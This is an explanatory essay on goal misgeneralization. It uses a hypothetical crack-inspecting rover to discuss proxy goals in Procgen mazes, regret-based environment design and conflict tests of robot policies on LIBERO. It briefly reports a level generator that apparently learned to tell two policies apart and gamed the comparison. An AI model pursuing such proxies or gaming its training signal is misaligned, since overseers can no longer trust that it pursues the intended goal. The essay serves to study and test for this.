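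The simulator needs both kinds of change for dust, which builds up over weeks but can wash off in a single shower. A dusty lens and a hazy morning both produce a pale picture, so they are hard to tell apart from one photograph. Several photographs show the difference, because haze thickens with distance and clears by noon, while dust stays in the same part of the image wherever the rover turns. A policy with memory can learn to tell them apart and to move closer to the panels when the lens is dirty. If the dust stayed constant throughout every training day, the policy could check for it once in the morning and would never have to notice that rain had cleaned the lens.

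## Training on situations that separate the goal from its proxies

Randomizing the physical conditions doesn't change where the cracks are, so the rover's training also needs levels where driving to the row ends scores badly. Researchers have used small games and mazes to study how many such levels training needs and how a program can find ones that no designer thought of.

### Correct rewards and wrong goals

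The earliest demonstrations, by Langosco and colleagues, used modified games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-like video games with procedurally generated levels. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, the only source of reward. The agents trained on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. The reward was correct and the levels were diverse, but training never separated "get the coin" from "move right" because the coin was always in the same position.

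Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed the coin far less often when it was randomly placed in 2% of the training levels, and larger shares helped further. They also calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than that, so the coin had some influence on them.

In their first maze experiment, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and enlarged that region in steps. The mouse improved, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This suggests that scattering cracks over the last three panels of each row would not be enough for the rover.

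A second maze had no favoured location. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding runs where the red line blocked the way to the gem), so it mostly followed colour rather than shape. Brown and Young found the opposite in their mazes, where agents usually followed shape over colour. Both teams used convolutional networks, a standard type for images, and both rewarded the right object. The feature a policy follows seems to depend on details of the network and the images that designers are unlikely to guess in advance.

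In the fourth game, Keys and Chests, the agent needs a key to open each chest and earns points only for chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When levels instead had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn proxies that use simpler features than the goal or that come up more often, and in this game the agent had to collect a key before each chest it opened.

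The training method in these games also produces a critic, a part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come. In CoinRun, the critic gave high estimates at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. The agent didn't follow the critic exactly. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. A critic can therefore learn a wrong goal that differs from the agent's, which is a problem for methods that use the critic to choose training levels.

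### Defining levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turned these case studies into a theory. They compare an intended goal and a proxy goal level by level:

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal there is also optimal for the intended goal.
- A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best return on the intended goal by more than C.

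The second definition requires only one such policy because a proxy often leaves choices open. Suppose the only crack on a farm is halfway along a row, and the rover can travel between the row's ends either along the row or round the outside, with both routes the same length. Both routes perfectly satisfy the proxy "go to the row ends". A rover that drives along the row may photograph the crack on its way, but one that goes round the outside misses it. The outside route makes the level distinguishing, even though a particular proxy-seeking rover might drive along the row.

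In the theory, a share α of the training levels is C-distinguishing, and this share rises to β in deployment. Designers don't need to know the proxy or the distinguishing levels beforehand, but the theory assumes that the simulator can produce those levels once they have been identified and that the reward is correct on them.

### Why a good average permits the wrong goal

Theorem 1 concerns the standard objective of maximizing average return over the training levels. Real training stops a little short of the optimum, so let ε be the shortfall the designers would accept or fail to notice, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. If α is at most ε, some policy comes within ε of the optimum in training, pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, and falls short there by more than βC.

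The proof constructs such a policy. On non-distinguishing levels, the policy does whatever is best for the proxy, which by definition is also best for the intended goal, so it loses nothing. On C-distinguishing levels, it picks one of the proxy-optimal behaviours that lose more than C. C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, and the policy cannot lose more than 1 on any level, so its average training loss is at most α. In deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels.

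For the rover, suppose the cracks are mid-row on one simulated farm in 200 (α = 0.5%) and, after a hailstorm, on nine days in ten (β = 0.9). Let ε = 1% and C = 0.8.

- Training loss: at most 0.005 × 1 = 0.005, which is inside the tolerance of 0.01.
- Deployment loss: more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of normalized return.

The theorem shows only that training could accept such a policy, not that it will find one. Raising α just above ε does not make the rover safe, because an average training loss of at most ε still allows an average loss as high as ε/α on the distinguishing levels. With a tolerance of 1% and a share of 2%, this bound is 0.5, so the rover could miss half of what it might have photographed on those farms. With a share of 10%, the bound is 0.1, and the total shortfall in deployment is at most 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the distinguishing levels there resemble those in training. This calculation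 is only an illustration, but it gives the designers a reason to aim for a share well above their tolerance.

### Minimizing the worst regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a different objective, called minimax expected regret. It involves an adversary, a program that picks the levels where the current policy has the highest regret. Training then looks for the policy whose worst case is least bad:

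choose π to minimize [max G(π; θ)], with the maximum over all levels θ

If a rover drives only to row ends, the adversary will pick farms with cracks mid-row, and the rover will keep losing points there until it learns to search for the cracks. The adversary doesn't need a list of proxies because it selects only for high regret, and a policy that pursues any proxy has high regret wherever that proxy fails.

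By Theorem 2, a policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best possible average return in deployment, whatever the values of α, β and C. The adversary could have picked any of the deployment levels, so the policy's average regret on them cannot exceed its worst-case regret. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero, because a policy that observes the whole level can act optimally in every one, so this policy's worst-case regret is at most ε. With the rover's numbers, the shortfall in average return is at most 0.01 instead of more than 0.72.

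Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse. Any policy that stays within ε of the best return under every possible shift must be within ε of the minimax optimum, even if another training method produced it.

The comparison makes minimax regret look somewhat better than it is, because ε is a much harder standard for it to meet. An average shortfall of 1% is easy to reach and to measure. A worst-case shortfall of 1% means that the rover's regret exceeds 0.01 on no farm in the space, and the designers would have to find the worst farm to confirm this. If their adversary finds only farms whose regret is within δ of the worst, the guarantee weakens to ε + δ. A δ of 0.05 would give a tolerable bound of 0.06, but if the adversary never tries a crack mid-row, δ may be as large as 0.8.

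A simpler objective, maximizing return on the worst level, does not work. Its adversary searches for levels where the policy scores badly, and the easiest to find are those where every policy scores badly, such as a farm in thick fog. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this objective, typically about 80% of the levels the adversary collected in one maze were impossible to solve, compared with about 18% of those their generator normally produced. The policies received so little reward that they became incapable even on ordinary levels. Regret avoids this problem because it stays low on levels where every policy scores badly.

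The rover does not observe the whole level. The best policy for one particular farm drives straight to its cracks, but the rover has to search for them, so it has some regret on every farm. Theorem 2 then needs a correction. Suppose that even the best searching rover has a regret of 0.30 on the hardest farm, and that the best one for the real farm would have a regret of 0.05 there. Once regret on the real farm is below 0.30, reducing it further does not improve the training objective, so the guarantee permits a shortfall of 0.01 + (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.26. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a possible remedy, a refined objective that continues to reduce regret on other levels once the worst case cannot improve.

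### Programs that search for high-regret levels

Nobody can compute an exact adversary for a realistic simulator. Unsupervised environment design methods approximate one by choosing training levels automatically, often based on estimated regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two of these methods.

Prioritized level replay (PLR) keeps a buffer of up to 4,096 levels. Part of the time, it draws new levels from the ordinary training distribution, runs the current policy on them without training it, estimates the policy's regret on each level and keeps the levels with the highest estimates. The rest of the time, it trains the policy on levels from the buffer and updates their regret estimates. ACCEL does the same, but it also creates new levels by making random changes to the ones it has just trained on, such as adding a wall, and keeps the new levels if their regret is high.

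The researchers compared both with domain randomization in three maze games on a 13-by-13 grid. They varied the share α of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. They then tested every policy on distinguishing levels.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share at which domain randomization learned the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
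| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, policies trained with domain randomization still did well on ordinary levels. On distinguishing levels, they scored badly on the intended goal but well on the proxy, as expected under goal misgeneralization. In Cheese in the Corner, all regret-based methods learned the right goal at a share of 1%, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret values did well in all three games at every nonzero share, down to one level in 100,000.

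The buffers showed why performance improved. With one exception, in Keys and Chests, the adversaries used distinguishing levels much more often than those levels occurred in the underlying distribution. The computing time was moderate. A run of either cheese game on one graphics processor took about 80 minutes with the regret-based methods and about 40 with domain randomization.

Training for longer is a partial substitute. In Cheese on a Dish, at a share of 0.1%, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1, since more training lowers ε. At smaller shares, domain randomization still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

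The proxy's visibility also mattered. The dish normally appeared in six of the agent's input channels and the cheese in only one. When the dish also appeared in just one, agents trained with any of the methods resisted the proxy fairly well, even at small shares. The rover's end posts are shiny metal, so they are easy to see. If the rover does not need them for navigation, its designers could blank them out of some training images.

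When the share was zero, neither PLR nor ACCEL had distinguishing levels to use, because the researchers had deliberately restricted ACCEL to changes that leave the cheese in place. When they allowed ACCEL to move the cheese anywhere, it learned the right goal even at a share of zero. An editor for the rover's farms should therefore be able to move cracks, posts and charging points, as well as mud and rocks.

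### Measuring regret

The exception was ACCEL in Keys and Chests, where it did worse than domain randomization when it had to estimate regret. The estimate was the highest return any run had earned on a level, minus the current policy's average return there. In a small maze, a mouse that heads for the corner will sometimes stumble on the cheese, so the estimate reflects the return it usually misses. In Keys and Chests, a high return takes several successes in a row, which rarely happens by chance when chests are scarce. The estimate was therefore too low on exactly the levels that separated the two goals, so ACCEL multiplied the wrong levels, which made its results worse.

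The problem disappeared when the researchers gave ACCEL exact regret values, which they obtained by solving each level with a separate program. The program computed the shortest path for the cheese mazes and compared 21,600 possible orders of collecting things for Keys and Chests. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that such solutions are rarely available, so designers usually have to estimate regret. It also cites an argument that the estimates become noisy when rewards are sparse, as they are for a rover that may drive for an hour between cracks.

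PAIRED, an early method of environment design, uses a second policy, the antagonist, to estimate the best return, and estimates regret as the difference between the two policies' returns. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this estimate can be zero on a level that is hard but possible, because both policies may fail at first. The level-generating program can also exploit the comparison. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a case in which it apparently learned to tell the two policies apart, and pushed harder on the main policy while making the task easier for the antagonist. The researchers never fully worked out how it told them apart.

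Other estimates rely on the critic. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) examines the common "positive value loss", which is high when the policy does better than its critic predicted. This is an odd way to find failures, since the policy tends to do worse than predicted on the hardest levels. The paper's alternative, maximised negative advantage, identifies moments when the policy was in a promising position and failed to use it. Suppose the rover comes within sight of three cracks and the critic predicts three points. If the rover then turns away and earns none, the best policy could presumably have earned about three more.

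The tests used mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the way to the goal, so the agent must first fetch a key. Only a very small share of random mazes required the key. PLR did extremely poorly with the older estimates, but with the new one it became the best of the existing methods. As the mazes grew, random sampling produced useful levels less often, and PLR and ACCEL fell well behind a generator that builds each maze while the agent explores it. That generator made training take about four times as long.

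Because a critic can overestimate the value of impossible levels, Mead and colleagues' new estimate sets the score to zero for any level that the policy has never solved. A rover that only visits row ends never solves a farm whose cracks are all mid-row, so this rule would exclude the farms that it most needs to train on. Another popular score, learnability, has the same weakness. It equals p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate, so it is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero when the policy always fails. Both scores are meant to improve skills, so it makes sense for them to exclude levels that are far too hard. But neither score distinguishes those levels from ones on which a capable policy always fails because it has the wrong goal.

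The rover's designers can do better than any of these estimates because their simulator has a list of all the cracks. A route planner with that list can work out how many cracks a rover could photograph that day. If the planner photographs 20 cracks and the policy photographs 2, the regret is at least 18 points, even if the planner's route is imperfect or the critic is too optimistic or pessimistic. Some of that gap will reflect the rover's need to search, so a fairer comparison uses a second planner that knows the map but has to find the cracks with the rover's own camera.

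Evidence from realistic robots is thinner and concerns capability. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared fourteen ways of choosing training terrain for five simulated four-legged robots. No method was among the best for every robot and test, and domain randomization over the full range of terrain was never among the best. On fairly easy random terrain, the Go1 robot succeeded 35% of the time with this randomization, 54% with ACCEL, and 62% when trained on easy terrain alone, with no search for regret. Success meant covering a minimum distance without falling, so the benchmark did not show whether any method affects the goal a policy learns. The results suggest that part of the apparent benefit of clever level selection may come from starting with easy levels.

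### A procedure for the rover

These results suggest four steps for the designers, to take before and during training.

Developers can list the proxies by asking, for each feature of the simulator, whether a policy could score well by following that feature and ignoring cracks. People who did not build the simulator may notice features that its builders take for granted.

**Generate levels that break each one.** The table gives some examples.

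| Possible proxy | Why it works in ordinary training | Level that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the row ends | Nearly all cracks are there | All cracks lie mid-row |
| Go to the metal posts | Posts mark the row ends | Posts are missing, or stand beside intact panels |
| Repeat the route that earned points this morning | Cracks keep to the same area all day | Hail at noon cracks panels elsewhere |
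| Photograph dark lines | Only cracks look like dark lines | Many intact panels have cable shadows |

A level only has to separate a proxy from the goal, not from other proxies. Choosing each crack's position at random, independently of everything else on the farm, breaks all the location proxies at once. Moving another feature along with the cracks can break one proxy while rewarding another. For example, if the program moves both the cracks and the posts to the middle of the rows, it breaks "go to the row ends" but rewards "go to the posts".

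The experiments support making at least 10% of training levels distinguishing ones, and since simulated farms are easy to produce, the designers could give these levels 30% or more of the training days. They should keep some ordinary farms, because policies in Keys and Chests that trained only on distinguishing levels did worse on ordinary ones. Ordinary farms also let the rover learn that row ends are a good place to start looking, which is useful as long as it keeps searching afterwards.

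These levels should probably be part of training from the start. When Brown and Young trained agents to seek one object and then another, the agents were still attracted to the first object's features after the second stage. Their attraction to a feature shared by both objects grew stronger and hindered them from learning to value the new feature beside it. Brown and Young's model explains this by proposing that training on an object changes the value of its features and similar ones but leaves others nearly untouched. A rover trained for a month to seek metal posts may therefore keep some of that attraction after a short period of corrective training. The effect of order was real but modest, since a version of the model that ignored order predicted behaviour almost as well.

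This is compatible with the advantage of an easy start that Gilewicz and colleagues observed. The first farms can have flat, dry ground and good light and still have cracks anywhere in the row.

**Searching for high-regret levels** is meant to find proxies that the designers haven't listed. If they already know a proxy, they can raise the share of levels that separate it from the goal, and domain randomization will probably be enough. The search needs the planner's estimate of regret and an editor that can change anything about the farm. For example, the designers could review the hundred farms with the highest regret each week and look for what they have in common. If the rover keeps failing beside white service vans, they have found a new proxy to add to their list.

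The designers can check the reward on these levels by writing a simple script for each proxy, such as one that drives from row end to row end. On a level meant to break that proxy, the script should earn little and the planner should earn a lot. If the script does well, the level does not separate the proxy from the goal. If the planner does badly, either the level is impossible or something is wrong with the reward. This check takes very little work because neither the scripts nor the planner need training. The designers should also look at a sample of the photographs that earned points, since both scores depend on the simulator's criteria for a usable photograph.

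### What the procedure cannot fix

Some proxies agree with the goal on every level that the simulator can produce. According to a lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), if two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation but differ sharply elsewhere, the training method may produce a highly capable agent that pursues the wrong one, and training would not penalize it. The rover's simulator might draw every crack with the same piece of graphics code. "Photograph cracks" and "photograph whatever this code draws" would then be the same goal in all simulated farms, but could differ when real hail leaves star-shaped fractures. To separate them, the designers would need pictures of many kinds of real cracks or a second way to draw cracks, since rearranging the farm would not change how the cracks are drawn. Other proxies fail only after more time than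 a simulated day allows, so no one-day level can distinguish them from the goal. Where training offers no distinguishing levels, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to methods that let the agent ask an expert for help, but the rover will have nobody to ask.

The reward can also be wrong in the levels that separate the goal from its proxies, because designers test a simulator mostly on ordinary days. Suppose the check for a usable photograph accepts pictures in which glare hides the crack, which happens only with mid-row panels at noon. In ordinary training, the error would affect a few points in a million. A regret-based search could make it common, because any run that earned these points by chance would raise the level's best known return, and the policy would then appear to have much to gain there. Training would concentrate on such levels and teach the rover to take photographs in which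 glare hides the crack.

The adversary may also never find the distinguishing levels. If they make up one farm in 100,000, a program that samples three million farms will sample about 30 of them, and it has to detect their high regret before farms with higher estimated regret replace them in the buffer. A search can also find most of the distinguishing levels but miss some. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested individual policies on 122 versions of one maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. Better training methods produced policies that succeeded at more positions, but some of the policies had blind spots, squares where the mouse failed to collect the cheese. A rover with a similar blind spot might inspect every part of a row except the panels behind the transformer, which would barely lower its average score on distinguishing levels.

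## Testing which goal the finished policy pursues

On ordinary farms, a policy takes nearly the same photographs whether it pursues the intended goal or one of its proxies, so its success rate there cannot show which goal it has learned. Testing it on ten thousand more farms of the same kind would only make the estimated success rate more precise.

The remedy is a conflict test, in which the tester builds a situation where the intended goal and a named proxy require different actions, keeps everything else the same, and records which one the policy pursues. The permeable wall in CoinRun did this by separating "move right" from "move to the wall". The record also needs a category for runs that pursue neither, because a plain count of failures would group a rover that drives skilfully to the wrong panel with one stuck in a ditch.

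### Agent or device

Langosco and colleagues give this three-way record a formal basis. They compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in one run. Either an agent produced it while pursuing some reward R, or a device d produced it, meaning a fixed rule for choosing actions that aims at nothing. Nobody knows which reward or which device, so each explanation averages over all the candidates, weighted by a prior η:

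p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over reward functions R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over devices d

A common choice is to make p(τ | R), the probability of a run τ if the policy is pursuing reward R, proportional to exp(R(τ)), so a run's probability grows exponentially with the reward it earns. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and its runs there are, on average, more probable under the hypothesis that it pursues a goal (p_agent) than under the hypothesis that it doesn't (p_device). The goals it may be pursuing can then be ranked by p(τ | R) η(R), where η(R) is the prior probability of R, because this product is proportional to the probability of R given τ.

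Langosco and colleagues computed both sums in a small grid, with one candidate reward for each square the policy could reach. When they moved the goal and the policy still went to the old square, the agent explanation was several million times more probable than the device explanation. When they moved the starting point instead, a policy that had memorized a single path got stuck, and the probability that it was an agent was about 7%.

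Nobody could compute these sums for a real farm. The rover's farm has 5,000 panels, which gives 2^5000 candidate goals even if every goal has the form "photograph this set of panels". A more realistic choice for p(τ | R) would require training a separate policy for each goal. Langosco and colleagues also concede that a useful prior over objectives is hard to define. The prior over devices matters just as much, because the policy under test is itself a device, and on average no other candidate explains its runs better. Without a small prior weight on such a complicated device, the test would always favor the device explanation.

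A conflict test is a more practical version of the same comparison because it considers only a few named candidate goals. For example, a tester could put the rover at 20 forks, each with a visible crack one way and a row end the other. A crack-seeking rover would turn towards the crack 90% of the time, a rover that seeks row ends would turn towards the row end 80% of the time, and an aimless one would turn either way with equal probability. If the rover turns towards the row end 18 times, the natural logarithm of the probability of its sequence of turns is −41.7 for crack-seeking, −7.2 for row-end-seeking and −13.9 for aimless turning. The turns are about 750 times more likely under the row-end goal than under aimless turning, and far less likely under the intended goal of seeking cracks than under either.

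However, a rover that heads for metal posts would have made the same turns, so a conflict test can distinguish only between goals that would lead to different behavior in that test.

### Robots that take instructions in words

The main current evidence comes from vision-language-action models. These networks take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and output the movements of a robot arm. Because the goal is in the instruction, a tester can change the goal without changing the scene, which is impossible with the rover. These models mostly learn by copying human demonstrations rather than from a reward, so goal misgeneralization applies to them by analogy, with correct demonstrations in place of a correct reward.

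LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, is the usual benchmark. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are its training tasks with the objects shifted by barely visible amounts. A policy can therefore score above 90% by replaying memorized movements.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, ran 21,350 LIBERO episodes with OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of the open robot model OpenVLA. In each conflict episode, they set up the scene of one task and gave the policy the instruction for another task that was possible in the same scene. They then checked the completion conditions of every task and recorded whichever one the policy finished first. Three of LIBERO's task suites differ in how much the instruction adds:

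- LIBERO-Goal uses one scene for ten tasks, so only the instruction identifies the task. The policy completed the instructed task in 97% of swapped episodes.
- LIBERO-Object gives each target its own arrangement of other objects, so the layout identifies the task too. The policy completed the instructed task in 0% to 1% of swapped episodes and the scene's usual task in 97% to 100%.
- LIBERO-Spatial has ten tasks that share one goal and differ only in where the objects start. No other instruction can be swapped in, so Xie and Alanwar could only make the instruction unreadable. The policy still succeeded in 61% to 64% of episodes.

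The Spatial result shows only that the policy often does not need the instruction. The Object result is more serious because the policy received a clear instruction and carried out a different task.

A single policy trained on all the suites followed swapped instructions in 98% of Goal episodes and 0% of Object episodes. The same network can therefore follow the stated goal in one kind of scene and ignore it in another, so passing the test on one kind of farm would not show that the rover follows instructions on others. The training recipe also matters. π0.5, another widely used robot model, completed the instructed task in 28% of swapped Object episodes, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%.

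A feature that coincides with the goal in the training data can become a proxy for it, but a test has to establish whether the policy uses that feature. Xie and Alanwar tried to create such a proxy by painting a coloured square in the corner of every LIBERO-Goal training image, with a different colour for each task, so that the square alone identified the task. The policy hardly learned to use it. When the square and the instruction indicated different tasks, the policy followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. Xie and Alanwar suggest that the pretrained model could already fit the data using the instruction, so the square could not improve the fit.

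*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that demonstrations in most robot data each contain many camera frames and actions but only one instruction, which encourages a network to predict actions from the images alone. Testing a policy without a valid goal exposes this habit. *InstructMove* (2026) tested π0.5 in 100 fixed scenes and found that it could locate a new target when the instruction described one, but often grasped something even when the instruction gave no valid target.

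### Goals that the network encodes but does not act on

A policy might carry out the wrong task because its network never encoded the instruction. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for the instruction inside the network. They asked four robot policies to pick up a different object in a familiar scene, with the new target visible and within reach. In LIBERO-Object, the policies went for the old target in 86.5% to 98.3% of runs. On real robots, π0.5 picked up the old target in 74% of runs and the new one in 6%, while GR00T N1.7 picked up the old target in 91% and the new one in 3%.

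Language still affected these policies, since replacing the instruction with a random sentence made all four succeed less often. In the two models that Jiang and colleagues probed, linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the network's internal activity, recovered the newly named object almost perfectly. But the probes used the activity belonging to the instruction's own words, where an object's name is hard to lose. The result shows that the network had not discarded the name, but not that it had found the object in the image. Jiang and colleagues do not claim to have established a cause.

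Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, intervened in the network. They swapped the requested object with another one and recorded where the gripper first closed. This shows the policy's choice even if it then drops the object. π0.5 closed on the requested object in its new position in only 29 of 200 episodes. In this model, the instruction can influence the arm by helping the network locate the named object in the image or by acting on the movement directly.

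| Connection blocked | Closed on the moved object | Closed on the object in its usual place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 of 200 | not given |
| Instruction to image | 0 of 200 | not given |
| Instruction to movement | 64 of 200 | 199 of 200 |

The network was therefore using the object's real position, but a learned link from the instruction to the object's old position usually overrode it. Familiar scenes hide this link because the object is still in its old position. Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the image's influence and suppressed the link while the policy ran, without retraining it. On LIBERO-Object tasks with moved objects, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, so at least some of the failures were not due to a lack of skill.

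An older model, π0, also went to the old places, but blocking either route never made it reach the moved object. Its attention did not follow the object to its new position either. π0 apparently had not located the target, although it behaved much like the newer model, which had.

The study also shows two ways a conflict test can mislead. First, moving an object could not reveal whether a policy was following the scene or the instruction, because either would lead it to the object's old place. Zhang and colleagues therefore left the scene unchanged and requested a different object. Three of the six models then went to the scene's usual target, while the three in the π family mostly went to where the newly requested object had stood in training. Second, a looser count had credited π0.5 with 42 successes instead of 29. The extra 13 were at locations where a different training task had kept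 its target, so the policy could have been repeating a movement learned in training.

### Which perturbations create a conflict

LIBERO-PRO changes one aspect of LIBERO's tasks at a time: the look of the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. Zhou and colleagues found that the success rates of policies that scored over 90% on LIBERO collapsed when objects moved or the task changed. One policy reached for a bottle of salad dressing after the researchers had removed it, and made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. The salad dressing task belongs to LIBERO-Object, where the layout is enough to identify the task, so Zhou and colleagues generalize too far when they infer that the instruction contributes little to the policy's decisions.

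Only some of these changes create a conflict. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, distinguish nuisance changes, which leave the familiar action correct, from counterfactual changes, which require a different one. A new colour or a paraphrase is a nuisance change, so a policy that replays its training can still score well. The overall LIBERO-PRO score averages over both kinds. The newest scores, which Singh and Kanjilal (2026) report in *RageVLA*, show how much this hides:

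| Policy | Overall score | New appearance or wording | Moved objects or new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| π0.5 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| RageVLA, small | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| RageVLA, large | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

OpenVLA and π0.5 have almost the same overall score, but OpenVLA never succeeded when the correct action changed. RageVLA trained on demonstrations that Singh and Kanjilal had rearranged so that objects stood almost anywhere on the table, much as the rover's designers can scatter cracks along the rows. When the researchers shuffled the list of object positions that RageVLA also receives, but left the camera images correct, success in familiar layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. This shows that the policy was using the listed positions to choose its movements rather than replaying a stored movement.

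Some published scores come from faulty tests. LIBERO-PRO's software takes the instruction from a file name that stays the same when the task changes, so many test programs give the policy the old instruction but score it on the new task. The leaderboard lists π0.5 at 0.01 on changed tasks, while an independent run with the correct instruction gave 0.26. Other episodes were impossible because the target started beyond the arm's reach, as it did in five of ten tasks when tests moved it 35 cm along one axis.

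Training a policy to rely less on one proxy can also make it rely more on another. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare π0.5 in *APT* with LangForce, a method that trains a policy to make more use of its instruction. On LIBERO-Goal, LangForce scored 11% on changed tasks and π0.5 scored zero, although the faulty instructions may account for part of that difference. When the objects were moved but the instructions stayed the same, LangForce scored only 4%, compared with 38% for π0.5. Xu and colleagues suggest that LangForce relied so heavily on language that it adapted less to what the camera showed. Testers should therefore repeat all the conflict tests after retraining a policy to remove one proxy.

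A large disturbance does not necessarily put the familiar movement in conflict with the goal. LIBERO-Plus, which extends LIBERO as LIBERO-PRO does, perturbs layouts, cameras, language and scenes. Zhang and colleagues measured 72.6% success for OpenVLA-OFT on the LIBERO-Plus layout test but 9.4% on LIBERO-PRO's test with moved objects. Presumably the familiar movement still works in many of the LIBERO-Plus layouts.

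### When disregarding an instruction is goal misgeneralization

The definition by Shah and colleagues requires coherent behaviour and the ability to achieve the intended goal. Policies that take instructions often behave coherently when they carry out the wrong task. Chen and colleagues labelled 381 runs of π0.5 on altered tasks and found that 69% followed a behaviour from training, 27% followed the changed request at least approximately, and only 4% moved without a pattern. In about a quarter of the runs, the behaviour from training might still have been correct. Excluding those runs, 87% followed a behaviour from training.

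Nine of the runs by Chen and colleagues are especially useful for telling errors of vision from errors of choice. In these runs, the researchers swapped the target with another object and then shifted that object by 10 cm. The policy followed the shifted object every time, although the instruction named the other one. It could see well enough to track the object when it moved, so it was not just repeating coordinates, but it had selected the wrong target.

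The ability to carry out the instructed task needs separate evidence. The intervention by Zhang and colleagues provides some for π0.5, because a policy that succeeds after a change to the balance between two routes already had the skill. When targets had moved more than 30 cm, they also gave the arm an artificial push in the correct direction, and it then reached 81% of them. There is no such evidence for π0. It moves smoothly to the wrong place, but this may be a failure of perception, in which it cannot connect the object's name with its new position.

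| Behaviour in the conflict | Follow-up check | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Skilfully serves the proxy | Remove the proxy's pull: the policy now achieves the goal | Goal misgeneralization |
| Skilfully serves the proxy | Remove the proxy's pull: the policy still cannot find the target | Perception failure; its goal remains unknown |
| Goes to the right target but fails to finish | Try the same action in an easy position: it succeeds | Capability failure, limited to hard positions |
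| Wanders, freezes or serves nothing | Restore the familiar scene: it works again | Capability failure under the new conditions |
| Behaves the same whatever the goal | Remove the goal altogether: still no change | Habit or proxy; vary other features to find which |
| Fails in any of these ways | A planner fails too, or the policy received the wrong inputs | Faulty test |

The same training data can cause a perception failure or a wrong goal. If an object always stood in one place during training, the network got little training in locating it. Adding scenes with the object elsewhere would help with either problem, but the diagnosis affects what the tester may conclude, because a policy that cannot detect the target provides no evidence about what it would do if it could.

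Chen and colleagues found that the policy's sensors must also be able to detect which action is correct in such scenes. When they mirrored the layout from front to back in one set of training scenes, the correct action changed but the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image, and success on familiar tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Conflicts that the sensors cannot detect are also unsuitable for testing.

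### A conflict test for the rover

The rover receives no instruction that the tester could change, so the tester has to move the cracks and the posts. Each trial starts with the rover beside panel 6 of a 50-panel row, five panels from the row end at panel 1 and five from panel 11. The camera can show a crack at either panel. In half the trials, the tester mirrors the arrangement at the far end of the row so that a habit of turning left is not mistaken for a goal.

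| Trial | Position of the crack | Position of the post | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Panel 1 | Panel 1 | Check that the rover works normally |
| Crack conflict | Panel 11 | Panel 1 | Separate cracks from row ends and posts |
| Post conflict | No crack | Panel 11 | Separate posts from row ends |
| Nothing to find | No crack | Panel 1 | Reveal habits when there is no goal |
| Ability check | Mid-row, both ends out of sight | Out of sight | Check that the rover can see and photograph such a crack |

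The light, the ground, the battery and the contents of the policy's memory must be the same in every trial. Memory is easy to overlook, but if the rover has spent the morning finding cracks at row ends, turning towards the row end may be a sensible way to find the next one. The crack must also be visible from the start, because a rover that is looking for cracks and sees none has good reason to begin at the row end. Its first turn would then not distinguish the intended goal from the proxy.

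The tester records the first panel the rover approaches, every panel it photographs and whether the pictures are usable. The results need different readings:

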